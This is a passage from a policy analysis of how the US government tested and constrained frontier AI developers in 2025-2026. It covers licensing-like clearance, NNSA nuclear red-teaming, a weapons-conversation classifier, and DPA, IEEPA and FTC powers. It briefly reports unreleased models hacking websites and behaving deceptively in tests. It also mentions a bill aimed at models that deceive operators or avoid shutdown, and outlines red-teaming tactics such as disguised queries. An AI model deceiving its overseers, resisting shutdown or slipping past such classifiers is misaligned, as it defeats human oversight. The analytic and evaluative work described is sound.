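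The administration answers that the framework is voluntary, as HSF Kramer notes, and it can point to the clause in section 3. It has not publicly rebutted its critics in detail. The table compares an ordinary license with the text of the order and with events in June and July 2026.

| | Ordinary license | Section 3 of the order | June and July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to release | The law requires it | Not required | OpenAI waited for clearance before the public launch of GPT-5.6 |
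| Standards | Usually public | Classified benchmark | No public standard |
| Choice of early users | Depends on the license | Developer and government together | Accounts differ on who decided |
| Cost of refusing | Legal penalties | None | Export controls on Anthropic, after what Sacks called a refusal |
| Appeal | To the agency or a court | None | None announced |

Whether the government approved GPT-5.6's early users is less clear than many accounts suggest. Altman told employees that the government was approving customers one by one. In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it was starting with "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government," which could mean that it informed officials without asking their permission. Altman's version is probably closer to the truth, because he knew what was happening and had little reason to exaggerate the government's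 control to his own staff, while the company had good reason to choose mild words in public.

Incentives can also make a program compulsory. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, hightechir points out that a company has to approach the government even to learn whether its model is covered, because the benchmark is classified. Participation is also commercially useful because the government helps choose partners. The newsletter considers that companies might ignore the framework if nothing forces them to join, but after June that looks unlikely for the largest developers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

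The administration can reasonably argue that this is not a licensing system. No public account describes a penalty for declining a test. Commerce acted against Anthropic over a flaw in a released model, before the framework existed, and OpenAI's public launch was only 13 days late. Developers of open models are outside the system, and many companies with less advanced models probably will be too, whereas a licensing law would normally cover everyone who sells the same kind of product.

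The Anthropic case also fits the licensing theory imperfectly. Officials had reportedly tested and approved Fable before its release, but Commerce restricted it three days after launch. A license holder can usually rely on the license until the agency follows a procedure to revoke it. Anthropic lacked that protection, which makes the government look worse than the licensing theory would suggest. Under the current system, a developer may need approval to launch a model, but approval does not guarantee that the model can stay on the market.

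"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes what OpenAI faced in the summer of 2026, when it needed the government's consent in practice and could expect trouble if it went ahead without it. It is unclear whether the term also fits the finished framework, because the public knows almost nothing about how officials have used the framework since August. Companies have also lost some protection because the system is called voluntary. Under an actual licensing law, they could normally read the standards, expect a decision by a deadline and challenge a refusal in court.

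The same lack of information makes abuse hard to detect. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened. He concedes that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. In early August, five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it was using and what the basis was for the controls on Anthropic.

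### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 relies on its six corporate signatories to check themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing." Three of the layers are internal to the company and one is an outside audit, so government testers have no role.

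The signatories are not the same companies that had testing agreements with CAISI in May.

| Company | CAISI agreement announced by May 2026 | Signed the accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes |

The outside audit is the most useful of the four layers, because employees and directors have a financial interest in a launch. Its value depends on who chooses the auditor, how much the auditor can see and whether anyone outside the company reads the findings. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but securities law sets standards for those audits and punishes false accounts. No comparable law backs the accord. A signatory that advertised an audit it never had might face a consumer-deception case, but one that quietly chose a lenient auditor probably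 would not.

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball treats the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing," and Sacks credited him with getting them to accept responsibility for safety. But the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations," which leaves room for stricter rules. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start."

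## Evaluation at the national laboratories

Tests for nuclear weapons risk depend on the Department of Energy (DOE) and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Testers at CAISI can check much of what a model writes about hacking by running the code, but they cannot check an answer about warhead design that way, and the people who know whether it is right are not allowed to discuss it with outsiders. DOE has the experts and the secure computers, but it needs the developer's cooperation to get an unpublished model.

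### Why nuclear tests need cleared staff

Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a private company works out for itself how a military radar operates, its notes generally aren't classified.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the information or where, so lawyers call such information "born secret." Read literally, the definition would cover a secret design detail that a chatbot worked out from public physics papers.

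A developer's safety staff usually lack the clearance to see Restricted Data, so they can't reliably tell a dangerous answer from plausible nonsense. A weapons scientist can, but isn't allowed to tell them, because confirming that an answer is correct would reveal a secret. Even a list of test questions could show which details matter. Cleared staff therefore have to do the sensitive work on classified computers and give the developer filtered results.

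It is unclear whether the Constitution allows the government to apply this rule to people who never had access to its secrets. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had no security clearance. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court decided the question.

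The laboratories also study biological, chemical and cyber risks, which the Atomic Energy Act does not cover. DOE's role in these areas rests on its expertise and facilities, and other agencies or private evaluators can do some of this work.

### Contracts and costs

A developer and a laboratory can work together in several ways, depending mainly on who wants the work done.

| Route | How it works | Who pays |
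| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | The laboratory and the company do research together under the Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980, as later amended | Each side covers its share; the company may give the laboratory money, but not the reverse |
| Strategic partnership project | The company hires the laboratory for work that private firms cannot readily do | The company, normally at full cost |
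| Interagency agreement | Another agency, such as Commerce, orders work from DOE, often under the Economy Act | The agency that orders it |
| DOE's own program | DOE or NNSA assigns the work to the contractor that runs the laboratory | DOE or NNSA, from money Congress has appropriated |

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) suits work on a new testing method that both the laboratory and the developer want to use, and it lets the laboratory withhold some of the results from the public for up to five years. A strategic partnership project is simpler but makes the developer a paying customer, which could discourage the laboratory from asking questions outside the agreed scope. Under an interagency agreement, the laboratory works for the government, but the agency ordering the tests must pay for them, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has little money.

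CAISI also uses CRADAs. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed agreements that give CAISI access to private benchmarks. The partners include the evaluation group METR and the research organization RAND. In its main account of its nuclear work with NNSA, Anthropic does not state which kind of agreement it used or who paid.

### From a threat to a score

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI and what is stopping them now. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is usually getting enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The basic science is about 80 years old, and North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot, according to an article excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. Testers therefore have little reason to worry about a model that explains fission, and more reason to worry about one that could replace a scarce specialist on a team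 that already has fissile material.

Experts then write questions about the steps where such help would matter. They ask some directly and disguise others as coursework or spread them over a long conversation. This is part of "red-teaming," in which testers try, as an attacker would, to make a system fail. To measure uplift, the experts also need to know what the same person could do without the model, using a search engine and a textbook.

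Researchers measure uplift with harmless substitute tasks because they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Los Alamos National Laboratory planned such a test in biology with OpenAI. Participants would carry out and troubleshoot a safe procedure made up of standard laboratory tasks, whereas earlier experiments had used written tasks. The researchers wanted to measure how much GPT-4o, which can work with images and speech as well as text, improved completion and accuracy.

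Suppose 20 people try a procedure without the model and 6 succeed, while 11 of another 20 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 25 percentage points (55% minus 30%). With groups this small, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about minus 5 points to 55, so the model might have helped a great deal or not at all. Larger groups would narrow the range, but few people have both the right skills and a security clearance.

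Graders have to separate correct, useful answers from those that only sound expert, since a confident but wrong answer might even slow an attacker down. The laboratory can then tell the developer which topics or kinds of request need stronger safeguards, often without explaining why. The developer has to take some of the findings on trust, and the public gets even less information.

### NNSA and the nuclear classifier

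NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a pilot in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to have a model evaluated with NNSA and the national laboratories in a Top Secret environment. The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and NNSA then tested successive Claude models on its secure cloud and gave Anthropic feedback.

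After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started working on a safeguard. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier that labels conversations automatically. Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025.

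Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) couldn't test the classifier on real conversations without exposing users' data to the government. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic instead used examples from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial prompts. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, then Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

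Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts, never flagged a harmless one, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts were weapons prompts (the 3.8 percent overall error rate divided by the 5.2 percent miss rate). A set of 300 would contain roughly 220 weapons prompts and 80 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the weapons prompts.

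In real traffic, by contrast, hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a bomb. A classifier that makes no false alarms in 80 tries could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 4 percent. Even at 1 percent, 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics would produce 1,000 false alarms. If the same traffic included 20 dangerous conversations, the classifier would catch about 19, and only about 2 percent of the conversations it flagged would be dangerous.

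The classifier did produce false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's actual traffic. It flagged some conversations that mentioned nuclear weapons only in discussing events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. These queries are better evidence than the artificial prompts because the testers weren't writing to fit NNSA's list, but Anthropic did not report how many they sent or how many the classifier missed.

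The classifier shows that an agency can turn secret knowledge into a working safeguard without sharing it. It is much weaker evidence that Claude is safe from nuclear misuse, because Anthropic published no results from the red-teaming and initially monitored only part of its traffic. A skilled weapons scientist might also word questions in ways the artificial prompts did not cover.

Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through an industry group. The Los Alamos study with OpenAI is the closest public parallel, but it concerned biology and tested people's performance instead of building a safeguard.

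Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon then put its work with NNSA in doubt. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson in March as saying that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology." It is unclear whether the nuclear tests continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has sections on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy but none on nuclear weapons. This doesn't show that the testing stopped, since NNSA's results may be classified. A president who orders agencies to stop using a company's products may also stop the government from learning about their risks.

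### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its first members came from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories joined, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). NIST reported that by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

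Taskforce members contribute their own experts, equipment and other resources, and work together on benchmarks, risk assessments and red-teaming, according to MeriTalk. If CAISI receives a model under one of its agreements with developers, it can ask a DOE chemist to judge the model's answers instead of hiring its own chemist. This gives a small office access to scarce skills at low cost, but members have other duties, and the taskforce cannot require a developer to do anything.

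DOE's role in the newer testing system is less clear. Section 3 of Trump's Executive Order 14409 does not name DOE, which is included only under a general instruction to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate." Omitting DOE makes sense for the NSA's benchmark, which measures hacking, but it leaves nuclear and biological tests to older and looser arrangements.

### Testbeds

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required the Energy Secretary to plan testbeds and tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. It defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing."

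Trump revoked that order but kept the idea, with a different emphasis. In the AI Action Plan, archived by AGORA, the White House recommended that DOE and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems in realistic settings and "translate them to the market." The plan gives farming, transportation and health care as examples. A hospital testbed can show whether a diagnostic tool makes mistakes, but not whether a chatbot can help a weapons program. The plan separately asks DOE to help develop the science of evaluating AI.

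Nuclear tests of AI models need computers that can lawfully hold both a large model and Restricted Data. In June, NNSA (2026) announced one possibility, a cloud system built with Amazon Web Services for information up to the Secret/Restricted Data level. NNSA presented it as a step in its own digital modernization, but a system like this could also make new models easier to test.

### The Genesis Mission

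On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a national program led by DOE to use AI in science. DOE is to build an "American Science and Security Platform" in phases through 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*.

By July 2026, officials had selected nearly 300 projects for funding under the program, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a project led by Idaho National Laboratory that uses AI to deploy nuclear energy faster. In June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that it developed with AI and 3D printing for less money and in much less time than usual.

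AI developers work closely with the national laboratories. NNSA (2025) reported in August that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos. OpenAI had earlier agreed to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Anthropic has a multi-year Genesis Mission partnership that could affect work at all 17 laboratories, according to AllMind's *Working with the US Department of Energy*. Congress gave DOE $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to build AI models with industry, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* explains.

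DOE is a customer and partner of the companies whose models it tests. This helps with testing, because scientists who use a model every day learn what it can do, and a developer is more likely to share an unreleased model with an agency it already works with. But a laboratory that depends on a model for its research has a reason not to report findings that might delay the next version.

The Atomic Energy Commission once had this problem because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it put promotion first. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the research and weapons work to an agency that became part of DOE in 1977. The comparison is imperfect because DOE doesn't regulate AI, but it suggests that officials who run Genesis partnerships should not also decide what the testers report.

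### What DOE cannot do

DOE cannot order a developer to hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. If a company refuses to take part, the laboratories can test only what the public can use or download. They could make testing a condition of joining a Genesis Mission project, but a company could turn the project down.

The Atomic Energy Act provides one narrow exception. If someone is about to violate the act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, as the government did in *The Progressive* case. The act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States. A developer that released a model after NNSA had warned that the model reliably gave out weapons designs might violate that provision. But the government would have to argue that releasing the model amounts to communicating the data, and it would face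 a serious First Amendment defense. The theory applies only to nuclear information, so DOE could not use it against a model that helps people make pathogens.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would make DOE evaluation mandatory. The table compares DOE's current position with the bill's text.

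| | DOE today | Under the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those that developers offer, plus any with published weights | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, for use in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Access | By agreement | Developers must provide code, training data, weights and other details on request |
| Release | DOE has no general power to stop it | Illegal if the developer has not complied |
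| Penalty for refusing | None | At least $1 million a day |
| Reports | Depend on the agreement | A formal report to the developer and yearly recommendations to Congress |

DOE would have 90 days to set up the program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Besides weapons risks, testers would look for other dangers, such as attempts by a model to deceive its operators or avoid shutdown. The bill would also treat publishing a model's weights as deployment, so it would cover the open models that the administration left out of its August 2026 framework.

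The minimum fine of $1 million is small for the largest developers. It is less than 3 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue at the rate the company reported in February 2026. But the bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose much more.

The computing threshold could also miss capable models. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, only 3 percent of the threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The NSA can adjust its classified threshold much faster, but outsiders cannot check it.

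The bill contains no funding. An earlier bill in Congress, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), would have required DOE to evaluate AI risks and provided $2.4 billion a year for five years for a wider AI program, but it did not become law. Without new money, mandatory testing might compete with the laboratories' other work, and a shortage of experts with security clearances could leave developers waiting.

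The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no later action. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the sponsors acted despite White House warnings that regulation could hold back innovation and help China.

The Senate bill would require developers to take part in evaluations and provide information, but it sets no passing score, so DOE could not stop a company from releasing a model that the evaluations found dangerous. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend standards and licensing rules, which Congress would then have to pass separately. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes going further by having NIST, the DOE laboratories and other agencies set hazard levels for AI, each with required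 safeguards, much as DOE already does for nuclear facilities.

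## Defense production, emergency economic powers and consumer protection law

In 2024 the Commerce Department ordered developers to reveal how they trained their models, which the Energy Department has no power to do. Commerce used the Defense Production Act, which can apply even to companies that don't export or sell to the government. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers dealings with foreigners even when nothing is exported, and the Federal Trade Commission Act covers how companies treat American consumers.

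### Information and production

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the act originally had seven parts, but Congress let four expire in 1953, including the powers to seize property and set prices. Two of the remaining powers matter most for AI.

Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, but it gives him no control over what a company makes or sells. BIS has mostly used it to survey industries that matter for defense, and last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A survey of about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing, listed by Newsroom America in November 2026, appears to be similar.

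The "priorities" power in Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to accept a federal order and fill it before anyone else's. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used this power to get masks and ventilators sooner. In a crisis, they could use it to get chips or cloud computing before other customers.

Title I also includes an "allocations" power over materials, services and facilities, which no President has used since the Cold War. In theory, Commerce could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, which would work much like a license. But recent administrations have used Title I to increase production of particular goods, not to restrict it.

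### The duty to report large training runs

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". The White House defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met this definition even if its safeguards blocked such requests.

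This definition is hard to apply before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Biden's order therefore set an interim test based on computing power. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A separate reporting requirement covered very large computing clusters.

By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. If 20,000 H100 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the training would take about 145 days.

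Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 percent of the reporting threshold of 10²⁶, so Meta did not have to report it on this basis. The formula leaves out later stages of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, and these stages have become a larger part of training.

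Developers above the threshold had to report how they trained their models and secured the training, who held the model weights and how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming. Commerce had begun requiring the reports by January 29, 2024, but published few details. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

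Critics argued that the Defense Production Act is meant for producing things, not restricting them. The Institute found this unconvincing, and it seems a weak objection to a demand for information, because section 705 doesn't require the government to order any production. The better objection is that Biden wanted continuing reports, whereas earlier surveys described an industry at a single point in time. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush warned that peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

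No court ruled on the reporting duty, and a President could bring it back by executive order while section 705 is in force. Unlike export rules and purchasing terms, the duty would give the government early notice of a model that a company is still training and may never sell abroad or to an agency.

### What the government could have demanded from Anthropic

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He never carried out the threat and instead designated the company a supply chain risk. The two actions are hard to reconcile, since the threat implied that the military needed Claude and the designation implied that Claude was a danger to it.

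Whether an order would have been lawful depends on what Hegseth asked for.

| Demand | Power | Legal strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information about Claude's training and safeguards | Section 705 | Strong |
| Fill military orders for Claude before private ones | Title I priorities | Strong |
| Keep supplying Claude on the terms already agreed | Title I priorities | Fairly strong |
| Supply the same models without the two limits | Title I priorities | Doubtful |
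| Retrain Claude to carry out any lawful request | Title I priorities | Weak |

Commerce's regulations generally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms, because the department had used Claude under them since 2024. The government could answer that a steel company should not be able to escape the act by adding a clause about which weapons may contain its steel. That argument is serious, and Commerce can override the exception for a particular order. But a court would then have to decide whether the power to prioritize an order includes the power to rewrite its terms.

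Requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude would go further, because the company would have to make a product it had never sold. Anthropic could also argue under the First Amendment that the government was dictating what its model says. Yet retraining may have been what the department needed most. Anthropic could not physically enforce its contract on the military's own systems, so any tendency to refuse that Claude had learned in training would have been the remaining obstacle.

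To control how Claude was distributed in the civilian market, the President would also have to find that it was scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). OpenAI's willingness to supply the Pentagon would have made that hard to show.

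A willful violation of Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be too small to deter a frontier developer, but its executives would care about the risk of prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

### An act on short extensions

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed in October 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that a law passed that November extended them to January 30, 2026. The annual defense act then moved the date to September 30. Congress has since extended it to December 11, 2026, through a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In early December, the provisions were still in force but due to expire within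 days, and Congress had not passed a long-term renewal.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government would lose section 705 and Title I but keep section 708, which does not expire. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense, with the President's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. It could be useful for joint safety commitments, because developers that agreed to limit the growth of their training runs might otherwise look like a cartel.

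A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act through September 2031. It would also limit the President's use of Title I priorities to addressing a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A contract dispute like the one with Anthropic would not qualify unless the President first connected it to one of these. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August.

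Presidents have read "national defense" broadly under the act's current text. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the administration has used Title III, the act's funding power, for coal plants, power lines and a natural gas pipeline. Biden had used the same power for clean energy. Frontier AI is arguably more closely connected to defense than any of these projects, so a challenge based only on the phrase "national defense" would probably fail.

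### Declared emergencies and foreign technology

IEEPA, a 1977 law, lets the President investigate, regulate or block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He can use these powers only during a declared national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. An emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, as Presidents routinely do. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs, but he can still block transactions.

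The President can use IEEPA to restrict services that fit poorly into export law. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. The President could therefore forbid American cloud companies from renting computing power to a particular Chinese developer, without having to prove that a chip or a set of weights had been exported.

The Commerce Department uses an IEEPA emergency to control technology coming into the country. In May 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. Under the supply chain rules that followed, Commerce can review a transaction involving technology from a supplier under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, and can prohibit the transaction or set conditions on it. China,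 Russia and Iran are among the listed adversaries.

Commerce used these rules in June 2024 to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States. The department could similarly stop a Chinese developer from selling a chatbot service to American power companies. Export rules would not block that sale because they cover technology that leaves the country, and purchasing terms would reach only the power companies that work for the government.

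The same rules would have been a poor basis for restricting Anthropic's Fable in June 2026. Harvard Law Review points out that Trump designed the 2019 order for imports, and that the agencies must identify particular countries or persons as adversaries. A ban on every foreign user would not fit those limits. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### Identifying foreign cloud customers

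Commerce's plan to identify foreign cloud customers relies on a separate national emergency over hacking from abroad. On January 19, 2021, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed Commerce to require American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers are. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could help hackers.

Commerce proposed a rule covering both duties in January 2024. Cloud companies would have to collect details such as a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and IP address, much as banks do for new accounts. They would also have to ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. If a firm in Dubai rented chips in Virginia to train a large model, it would not need a license, but the cloud company would have to establish who owns the firm and, if the model could help hackers,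 report the training to Commerce.

The proposal has not become a final rule. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to require training reports, but his own 2021 order still supports identity checks. The November 2026 chip rule fills part of the gap by requiring chip sellers and data centers to check for Chinese customers. The government would not learn about the firm in Dubai through that rule if no Chinese company were involved.

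A determined buyer can evade identity checks by using a front company or a stolen identity. The checks would still help investigators trace a customer after an attack, which seems a more realistic aim than stopping every dangerous customer in advance.

### The exclusion of informational materials

IEEPA does not let the President regulate the import or export of "informational materials," such as books, films, photographs and news feeds, in any format. Congress added this exclusion, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. The exclusion does not cover materials that were already under certain export controls.

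In 2020, Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but federal judges blocked him, partly because IEEPA excludes informational materials, which the app's users share. Congress had to pass a law aimed at the app in 2024.

No court has decided whether the exclusion covers AI models. There is a fairly good argument that it covers published weights, since they are a finished file that people share much as they share other digital works. The government could answer that weights are closer to a machine, because people download them to use, not to read.

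The Treasury applies IEEPA's exclusion for informational materials only to materials that already exist. A chatbot's reply does not exist until the user asks for it, so the Treasury could treat it as a made-to-order service, even though it looks more like ordinary information. On that reading, IEEPA would give the executive branch more power over a paid chatbot service than over a free download, although the download is much harder to recall.

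### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a statute that bans unfair or deceptive practices in nearly every industry, and it can act without a foreign element or a defense purpose. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

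If an unreleased agent broke into a billing company during testing and exposed patients' records, the FTC would have a plausible unfairness case against the developer, because the patients could not have avoided the harm. The developer might argue that testing makes its models safer, but the FTC could reply that a properly isolated test has the same benefit. If the developer had advertised that its tests were sealed off from the internet, the FTC could add a deception claim.

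A developer that warned customers about a dangerous ability would be much harder to accuse of deception. The FTC would also have difficulty proving unfairness before a catastrophe happened, because it would have to show that the injury was likely. Its statute therefore suits actual incidents and broken promises better than forecasts about future models.

To investigate, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. The recipient can ask the commission to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The FTC can also study an industry by requiring companies to file special reports, even if it does not suspect any of them of a violation. It did this in September 2025 with seven companies that offer AI companion chatbots.

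The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It more often obtains an order, commonly lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company violates it. Such an order may require a security program with outside assessments. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. Settlement terms like these could resemble license conditions, but they bind only the company that signs them.

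### The 2026 investigation

The FTC opened its investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. The confirmation came one day after developers signed the White House's self-regulation accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The investigation covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and the FTC also planned to ask the evaluation group METR for information, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The FTC generally could not sue METR under this statute because METR is a nonprofit, but it can still question METR as a witness.

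On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The marketing materials matter because the FTC can compare the companies' promises with their internal documents.

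Export rules and purchasing terms would not normally give the government such a broad view of a developer's dealings with the American public. Officials might learn what a model can do through a testing agreement, but not whether the company knew about a flaw when it advertised the product as safe.

On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and had warned them that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It also said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. OpenAI had received its document demand on the same day as Anthropic,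 so the timing of the testimony demand is only weak evidence that the FTC singled Anthropic out.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which makes it harder to separate the investigation from the administration's wider AI policy. In early October, the Force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix security incidents. A White House task force cannot impose that duty by itself, but if a company publicly promised to comply and then concealed an incident, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception.

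## Why executive action is politically easier than a statute or a new agency

Trump could set up the Super Intelligence Force by announcing it. A new agency with power over AI developers would require Congress to pass a law and provide money. A law needs a majority in the House and usually 60 of the 100 senators, because a minority can otherwise block a vote by prolonging debate (a filibuster). The President must then sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override his veto.

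Federal AI policy comes from the executive branch largely because so many people can block a law. Supporters of executive action also argue that it is fast and uses existing staff, that national security has political appeal, and that voluntary terms are mild. These advantages are real, but most are smaller than they seem.

### The advantage of moving first

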